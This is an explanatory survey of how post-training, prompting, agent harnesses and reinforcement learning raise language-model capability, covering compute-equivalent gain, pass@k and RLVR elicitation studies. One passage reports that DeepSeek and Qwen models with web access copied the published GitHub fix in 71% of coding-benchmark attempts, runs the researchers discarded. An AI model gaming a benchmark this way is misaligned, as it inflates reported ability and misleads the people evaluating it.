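AECI uses the same statistical method as the public index, but it mixes Anthropic's internal benchmarks with outside ones and can score a model from any subset of them, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders can't recompute the scores because they have no access to the internal benchmarks. Kaplan was also arguing against OpenAI's proposal and had an interest in choosing cases where loss and capability diverge. However, the largest gaps in the table use losses that OpenAI itself published.

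凤凰网 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This favours Claude in comparisons between the two companies but does not affect comparisons between OpenAI's own models. The 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is more open to question, since newer benchmarks favour the strengths of reasoning models. An index with more weight on writing or general knowledge would probably narrow that gap, but it is unlikely to erase the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which also differ widely on benchmarks such as the AIME.

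The scores are uncertain by a few points. On the public index, Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If AECI is about as precise, the gains of 10 points or more in the table are too large to be noise, but the 2.9-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 could be.

### The Sonnet series

The three Sonnets help show how much post-training can add before a developer trains a model to write long chains of thought. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgrade under the same name, commonly called Claude 3.6, that October. Both were chat models. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, was Anthropic's first reasoning model. The three models' equal pretraining loss is consistent with Amodei's remark about the role of post-training in 3.6 and 3.7.

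The score rose by 2.9 points from 3.5 to 3.6 and by 7.6 from 3.6 to 3.7. By these scores, a little over a quarter of the 10.5-point gain came before the switch to a reasoning model. Because 2.9 points is within the likely margin of error, the true share could be close to zero or closer to half.

The other 7.6 points also reflect both extra training and extra test-time compute, since Anthropic's best settings for Claude 3.7 presumably include long reasoning. Ord's comparison of the same two models suggests that some of the 7.6 points would remain if Claude 3.7 had to answer briefly, but the comparison can't be converted into index points.

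Over the eight months, the Sonnets gained index points at a rate of about 16 a year. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the frontier, the best models from any developer. Anthropic therefore roughly kept pace with the frontier without any measurable improvement in its base model.

Anthropic gained less from the move to reasoning than OpenAI, which added 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread of short posts begun in 2024, points out that the acceleration of 2024 appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. The thread suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both accelerations and that Anthropic adopted it later. If so, Claude 3.7 had received only a little reasoning training. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that helped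 its staff develop new models, and the loss figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The series also starts too late to measure everything that post-training added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been through instruction tuning and human feedback when it scored 130, so the 10.5 points added by further work exclude its earlier gain over the base model. Measuring that earlier gain would require an index score for the base model, which would depend heavily on the prompts and tools that the testers gave it.

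## Prompts, tools and compute-equivalent gain

Some of the largest recorded gains came from changing only the prompt. In 2022, researchers found that large language models did far better at school mathematics when the prompt led them to write out their working. The weights did not change, so the gain came entirely after training.

### Writing out the steps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved word problems in front of each new question. Standard prompts gave only the question and answer for each solved problem, while chain-of-thought prompts also included the working. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model has to work out how many it has now. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 +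 6 = 9, and answered 9.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. PaLM and LaMDA are Google models.

| Model | Examples with answers only (%) | Examples with working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8B parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA, 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| text-davinci-002 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| code-davinci-002 (GPT-3.5 base model) | 19.7 | 63.1 |

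Eight examples are far too few to teach a model arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the weights. The last row bears most directly on latent capability because OpenAI built ChatGPT on the same base model. ChatGPT later scored 74.9% on this test in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*, and a better prompt takes the base model about four fifths of the way from 19.7% to that score. The prompt helped only models that pretraining had already made capable enough. The smallest PaLM gained nothing, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

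"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also used LaMDA to test why writing out the reasoning helped on math word problems. When the prompt led the model to write a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, accuracy was 6.4%, about the same as with no working. Writing the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%. Extra tokens were therefore not enough, and the model had to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them. Some of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. When a Python program redid the arithmetic in the written working, UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, went from 12.5% to 28.3% on another set of word problems, while the largest PaLM model gained less than a percentage point.

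*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) dropped the solved examples from the prompt and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used a computer search to find better wording, which raised accuracy only slightly further, to 43.0% on GSM8K and 82.0% on MultiArith.

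The benefit depended heavily on the task. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) reports results for Kojima's phrase on ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 57.6% at joining the last letters of several words, but fell from 72.6% to 64.6% on commonsense questions.

The choice of examples also mattered a great deal on some tasks. In the study by Wei and colleagues, two of the researchers failed to write a chain-of-thought prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. Had the third not tried, the team could reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

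### A common unit

A ten-point gain in school mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a unit for such comparisons. They surveyed published methods for improving a model after pretraining and sorted them into five types:

- tool use, such as fine-tuning a model to call a calculator or a search engine;
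- prompting, including solved examples and requests for step-by-step working;
- scaffolding, which means programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of it;
- solution selection, in which the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one;
- data generation, which means making more or better examples for fine-tuning.

Their unit is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model pretrained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score. Then

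$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they estimated $C'$ from published results. The simplest way is to find a small enhanced model that beats a larger plain one. In the GSM8K results above, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with working (29.9%) beats the 540-billion-parameter PaLM without it (17.9%). Google trained both on about the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times (540/62) as much compute to train. On this test, the prompt therefore helped more than a roughly ninefold increase in training compute.

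The other way uses a scaling curve, which relates score to pretraining compute. Take OpenAI's work on process supervision, which used people's marks on each step to train a verifier, a model that scores candidate solutions so that a program can submit the best one. The calculation has four steps:

1. With a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right, the smaller model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems.
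2. With the same kind of verifier, a model that had roughly 200 times the pretraining compute solved 72%, so a factor of 200 bought 20 points.
3. Process supervision added about 8 points to the smaller model's score.
4. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points cost 8/20 of the logarithm of 200. The gain is $200^{8/20} = 200^{0.4} \approx 8$.

The straight line in the last step is a strong assumption. Applied to PaLM on GSM8K, it gives a gain of about 200 from step-by-step prompting, since the plain model gained only 8.3 points from a ninefold increase in compute and the prompt added 20.3. Davidson and colleagues used such a line for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, and got 1,700 on a hard mathematics test. Adding a vote among many answers raised the figure to 1.2 million. They found some of these numbers implausible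 and put lower bounds in their summary instead:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on short programs | None | About 80 times |
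| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on coding puzzles the model wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers) | Over 67 on two hard tests, about 5 on two easier ones | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

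Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as increasing pretraining compute more than fivefold would have, and for many the equivalent increase was more than twentyfold. The extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, with Minerva the main exception. Several of the methods that needed little or no training greatly increased the compute needed for each answer.

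InstructGPT's figure is based on how often raters preferred its answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it to improve, and Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting may also be too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a later family of Anthropic models, the gain was only 1.2 to 2 times on seven of eight datasets, though these datasets involved less mathematics. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so they could not calculate a meaningful gain.

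### What post-training added to GPT-4

METR (2024), one of the few outside groups able to test a GPT-4 base model, measured how much OpenAI's post-training added on 195 tasks that need a series of actions, such as building a small web service or repairing a broken server. Each version of the model ran in the same simple program, which let it issue commands. The base model completed 5% of the tasks (give or take 2 points), even with a demonstration in its prompt, and the June 2023 release completed 30% (give or take 6). Switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 produced a similar gain. Davidson and colleagues guess that GPT-4 took about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, which would make the compute-equivalent gain from post-training very roughly tenfold.

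METR then put considerable effort into improving the agent. It rewrote the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two publicly available agent programs did worse than METR's simplest agent when using the same model.

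These results suggest that outsiders struggled to add much more once a developer had done competent post-training. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so a better prompt might have closed part of the gap between 5% and 30%. METR had also kept some types of task only after checking that a GPT-4 Turbo agent could do at least one of them, which may exaggerate differences between models in that range. It was also limited to fine-tuning GPT-4 through OpenAI's public service, and it expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

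### What reasoning training is worth

Epoch AI has estimated the compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models. For OpenAI's models, it fitted an S-shaped curve to benchmark scores and pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by the compute for GPT-4o. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate science questions. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they came from.

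Part of the gain comes from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.6 with Claude 3.7, with and without the newer model's extended thinking, and attributed the gain about equally to training and longer thinking. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.6, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Ord compared the same two models and attributed more of the gain to longer chains of thought than to training.

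The estimated gain also depends on the choice of curve. A broader Epoch AI dataset, which covers models from many developers, shows GPQA Diamond scores rising about 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. In OpenAI's own tests, o1 scored 26.7 points above GPT-4o, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 170 on that slope. This is a rough check because the scores come from different test runs, but the gap between 9 and 170 is too large for testing differences alone to explain. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may underestimate the gain, because the curve attributes improvements from better pretraining methods to pretraining compute.

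Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. Guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction were among the tasks that barely improved. The gains were broader than those from many earlier enhancements, although benchmarks tend to have the checkable answers that suit reasoning training.

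### Agent software around a fixed model

By 2026 the most widely used enhancement was the coding-agent harness, and its makers advertised the points it added to benchmark scores. To check such claims, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also reran the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that earlier comparisons had lacked. Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

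On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points. Among the exceptions, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit the length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. Costs varied more than scores. The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for one model, but under 10% more for others. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three other models. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

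Older models depended more on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands, a more elaborate harness, added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 5.5 to Claude 4 Sonnet's. They suggest that developers may have trained newer models specifically on this kind of task.

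On less familiar tasks, a good harness can still matter. Hu and colleagues found that stronger models gained most from an elaborate harness on a benchmark that requires writing a whole program from scratch. Claude Code raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 52.3. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks such as finding facts on the web and in files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst after Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and 14 points higher with those runs included. Before collecting the data, Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this.

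Two features of the GAIA study probably widened the gap. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, and Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode. A scaffold that makes a model plan and then check its work may partly replace the reasoning that a reasoning model does unprompted. Hu and colleagues also tested with reasoning off, whereas Liu and Han set it to high for the models that offered the choice. The large harness effects may therefore be less informative about how people normally use these models in 2026.

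Comparing scaffolds without rerunning each one can overstate how much capability a better scaffold would bring out. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that with one fixed model, the best of five scaffolds solved 147 software issues, while 184 were solved by at least one of the five. It treats the other 37 as issues that a better scaffold could solve. Given Liu and Han's result, five runs of the same scaffold would also have solved more issues together than any single run, so some of the 37 are due to chance.

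### Where the unit breaks down

A compute-equivalent gain applies only to the task and model size for which it was measured. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual questions, but it did not significantly improve on translation, even though it had a translation tool. Researchers also tend to publish results from tests on which their method does well. A very high gain can also mean that extra pretraining compute hardly helps on that test, so even a modest improvement is equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

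Compute-equivalent gain also measures the size of an improvement but not its source. Step-by-step prompting adds no information about the problem, so its gains are good evidence of latent capability, but a search engine supplies facts that the base model may never have learned. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs because scores obtained that way would have measured the tool.

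The gains from separate enhancements also do not simply multiply. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, using Qwen3.7-Max. Better file tools added 4.6 points and specialised helper agents added 5.9, but all the components together added only 7.4. One component, which shortened the conversation history, lowered the score by 4.9 points when used alone. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, though few studies in their survey reported both separate and combined results. Their figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two gains, 30 from instruction tuning and 130 from reinforcement learning. This is valid only if instruction tuning gives just as large a gain in a model trained with 130 times the compute.

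This makes it hard to forecast how much more models can gain from enhancements. Davidson and colleagues thought that voting among many answers was probably a one-time gain, while tool use, agent design and fine-tuning data could keep improving. The release of o1 nine months later fits that expectation. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to predict such gains in units of compute, but they describe much of their work as guesswork published ahead of experiments.

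Some abilities have no compute equivalent. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play Minecraft and saves the code for each skill it learns, or for a system in which GPT-4 searched the web and operated laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals. No amount of pretraining would let a model run a reaction without laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent program with another instead. The harness studies of 2026 do this, but they report their results in percentage points, so gains on different tests are again hard to compare.

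## Whether reinforcement learning elicits capability or creates it

Researchers have compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with their own base models, because the size of a gain does not show where the ability came from. These comparisons need a stricter definition of latent capability, since under a loose one every base model would count as already able to do everything.

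### Latent within a budget

A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so a base model has some chance of producing any finite text, including a correct proof of any theorem. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that this sense of possibility is too weak to be useful, and instead ask what a model can practically produce within finite limits on sampling, search and training.

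A claim that an ability is latent should therefore name the base model, the prompt, the sampling method and the number of tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, it fails every time with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success on one try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
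|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1% |

A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries looks impossible after 16 attempts, but the model will probably solve it at least once in 1,024.

In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers draw $n$ answers, count the number $c$ that are correct, and work out the chance that a random $k$ of them would include at least one correct answer:

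$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 128 answers are correct, the estimate of pass@16 is 1 − (112 × 111)/(128 × 127), or 23.5%. This estimate is less noisy than drawing 16 answers and checking whether any are correct.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. A programmer with good tests can run 256 candidate programs and keep one that passes, but a patient given 256 different answers to a medical question has no similar way to find the correct one. Ability that appears only at pass@256 may therefore be far from usable capability.

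### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, coding and image-based problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They reasoned that if RLVR teaches new skills, a trained model should solve problems that its starting model cannot solve even with many tries.

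They found the opposite. The trained models were ahead on one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the starting models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it along the way:

| Updates | Training problems, 1 try (%) | Training problems, 256 tries (%) | New problems, 1 try (%) | New problems, 256 tries (%) |
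|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-try accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while the share solved within 256 tries fell by about 5 points. After update 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, so much of the later improvement was probably specific to the 2,000 training problems.

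Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of tries, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average on one try rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 tries per problem, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each one, while the trained model solves only the first, for an average of 50%. The base model overtakes the trained one at 14 tries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains such crossings by noting that RLVR maximises average reward, so an update that helps many problems can push others out of reach.

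On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Results were similar on one block of problems from a coding benchmark, where the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, though one of those 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

Pass@k can detect new ability. Yue and colleagues also tested a model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. That model scored well above its base model at every number of tries.

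### Getting the gain without the training

If RLVR only makes good answers more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model should give much the same improvement. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer to a power, in their case 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Computing these new probabilities for all possible answers is infeasible, so the program approximates them. It writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions to decide whether to keep the new one. It repeats the rewriting step ten times for every 192 tokens, which takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method needs no training or answer checker.

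| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (% correct) | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Low temperature is an ordinary setting that favours the most likely tokens at each step. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, this setting alone gave the base model two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the base model can do more than the first row shows.

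The trained models in this comparison were also fairly weak. The trained Qwen model's answers averaged 671 tokens, against 600 for its base model, so it had not learned to write the long chains of thought typical of reasoning models. Phi-3.5-mini barely improved at mathematics after reinforcement learning and got worse at coding, so outperforming the trained version proves little.

Power sampling worked poorly on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on the AIME with Qwen3-4B. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8%, about the same as always choosing the most likely token (13.3%), while the version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 22.9%. On the 2024 problems, it did no better than ordinary sampling. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%.

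Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) got better results with a much simpler intervention in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with a paragraph break, then the word "Okay". This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, an opening with "Alright" raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

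The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled answers after each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most. With the chosen opening, responses became longer, from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens on average for Olmo, but the opening still helped when they cut all responses to the same length. Reinforcement learning raised the probability of Olmo's opening from 14% to 65%. When the researchers also fixed the opening during training, further training added little.

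Two such tokens carry no information about the problem, so this is very strong evidence that the ability was already in the base model. But the base model had probably acquired it from other models. Late in Olmo's pretraining, its developers include reasoning traces written by models, 83% of which begin with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout this data and repeated that stage of training on a smaller scale. When its answers began with "Chicken", the model then scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the edit. Beginning with "Okay" still worked, and had helped even before this late stage, so the traces cannot be the only source of its effect.

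Developers of newer base models have in effect moved some reasoning training into pretraining. An elicitation result for Olmo 3 is therefore weak evidence about the base model behind o1, which OpenAI pretrained before reasoning models existed.

### A few decisions

Zhang and colleagues also measured where the trained model's advantage arises. They ran Qwen3-4B and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else.

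| Method | Accuracy on one try (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 |
| Base model, first word fixed as "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Base model, first word fixed, its own likeliest token wherever the two models differ | 14.7 |
| Base model, trained model's token wherever the two models differ | 18.4 |
| Trained model | 19.3 |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the gain. The combination also kept more variety than the trained model alone. With 256 tries, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

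The base model wrote 96% of each solution, which supports the elicitation view. However, the few borrowed tokens changed all the text that followed and made answers almost twice as long. Similarly, a chess player who took a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would win more games, but most of the added skill would be the grandmaster's. The base model did not make these choices on its own, and inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the benefit.

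Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, examined the 29 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved every one at least once in 64 tries. The result is clear, but the set was easy, because the base model already succeeded on 23.5% of single tries. These were problems on which its most likely answer was wrong.

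Du and colleagues also found that much of the early gain came from formatting. For another small model, they counted answers as correct only if they were in the training format. Training raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5%, mostly because the model learned to mark its answers properly. Adjusting the base model's internal activity without training gave 19.2%. After 2,000 further training updates, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they consider a modest but real gain in reasoning. They cite Liu and colleagues' ProRL (2025), which reports that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

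### Small improvements that multiply

The main argument that reinforcement learning can create capability rests on multiplication. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, it gets all ten right with probability

$$0.5^{10} = 0.00098,$$

or about once in 1,024 tries. If training raises each step to 95%, the probability becomes

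$$0.95^{10} = 0.60.$$

Suppose a problem takes 10 independent steps, and reinforcement learning raises the model's chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%. The model could already do every step some of the time, but its success rate on the whole problem rises from about one in a thousand to about 60%. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from about one in a million to 36%.

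Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the base model gets. With 128 tries, it would have only a 12% chance of solving the ten-step problem at least once, so a researcher would probably conclude that it could not do it. With 1,024 tries, the chance would be 63%, and the same researcher would probably call the ability latent. With 20 steps, the model would almost never succeed even in 1,024 tries.

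Wang, Li and colleagues say that a model cannot solve a problem if its chance of success is below 2.3% per try, roughly the highest rate still consistent with 128 failures in a row. They say it can if the chance is at least 12.5%, or one expected success in eight tries. In their example, a problem takes five steps, and training raises the model's success rate on each step from 30% to 70%. Its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.24% to 16.8%, crossing both thresholds. But a model with a 0.24% chance per try would succeed at least once in 1,024 tries 92% of the time, so by the test that Yue and colleagues used on the AIME, the base model could already solve the problem. Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from how many tries they allow.

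To test the account, Wang, Li and colleagues invented several algebraic systems that no training text would contain. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The product of a model's success rates on the individual steps was a good predictor of its success on whole chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the final answer wrong, so a reasoning model that notices and corrects a mistake would do better than the product suggests.

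### Combining skills

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn to combine different skills, which is not the same as carrying out longer chains of familiar steps. The skills were functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a word and another double each letter, so applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". The models first learned the functions separately. After reinforcement learning on some combinations, they could handle combinations they had not seen, including ones that chained more functions than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task for which they knew only the separate parts. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of this generalization.

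In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report the result that is hardest to explain as elicitation. They trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical expressions, rewarding only the correct final answer. Within 16 tries, the trained model reached short, valid solutions that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. It had learned to compress several rewriting steps into one, and it could use these shortcuts with new variables and on a type of expression that had never required them in training. They also trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what its pretraining had contained. In that setting, reinforcement learning built new strategies only when pretraining had already organised the basic steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten.

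Other experiments found smaller gains. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that training on separate skills may not be enough to teach models to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. This fits the findings of Yuan and colleagues, who included combinations in training.

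It is harder to reconcile with the algebra experiment, in which practice on single operations was enough, probably because the tests listed the operations to perform and the model did not have to work out which skill to use next. In *How does RL induce skill composition*, Park, Kaur and Arora warn that researchers often confuse the ability to combine skills with the ability to handle longer problems. The algebra results mostly concern the ability to handle longer problems.

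In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) looked directly for new strategies after reinforcement learning and found none. They invented an arithmetic with eleven symbols and gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model two types of problem: carrying out a list of operations, and finding an unknown starting value from the result. Some versions of the model were trained only on worked solutions that went forwards through the operations, some only on solutions that went backwards, and some on both. All three groups scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only models at about 50%, while those trained on both reached at least 95%.

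Reinforcement learning had taught the last group which method suited which problem. The other models never discovered the method they lacked, although it would have earned them more reward. But the trained models became more accurate at the methods they already had, which is enough for the multiplication argument.

### Four regimes

Li and Liu offer a way to fit these results together. They start with an idealised account of reinforcement learning that includes a penalty for drifting from the base model. If $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to a prompt, $R(y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model has

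$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the right answer has a base probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the right answer to only 0.27%. With $\beta = 0.2$ it reaches 13%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it reaches 96%. A small change in the strength of the penalty can therefore turn a rare answer into the usual one. This may look like the sudden arrival of a new ability, but the formula only rescales probabilities that the base model already had.

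The authors then distinguish four regimes by how easily the base model reaches the desired behaviour:

| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common under ordinary sampling | Make it reliable |
| Tail reweighting | Rare on one try, regular over many | Make it common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Behind a series of unlikely steps | Reach it, for example through search, interaction or tools |
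| Unsupported | Practically absent | Bring in new information |

Li and Liu count the top two rows as elicitation, and they count a gain as creation when post-training extends what the model can practically reach. The regimes do not correspond to training methods, since supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can create capability and reinforcement learning can merely elicit it. Li and Liu offer no single way to measure the boundaries between regimes, so their scheme clarifies the debate but does not settle it.

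The results above fit this scheme reasonably well. The two-token openings and the 29 school problems involve behaviour that was common or slightly rare. Yue and colleagues mostly saw tail reweighting. The shortcuts found by Abdulsalam and colleagues lie across a barrier with any budget up to about a thousand tries.

The formula gives the result of perfect training, but in practice a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across five small models, standard RLVR lowered the average share of hard problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 percentage points.

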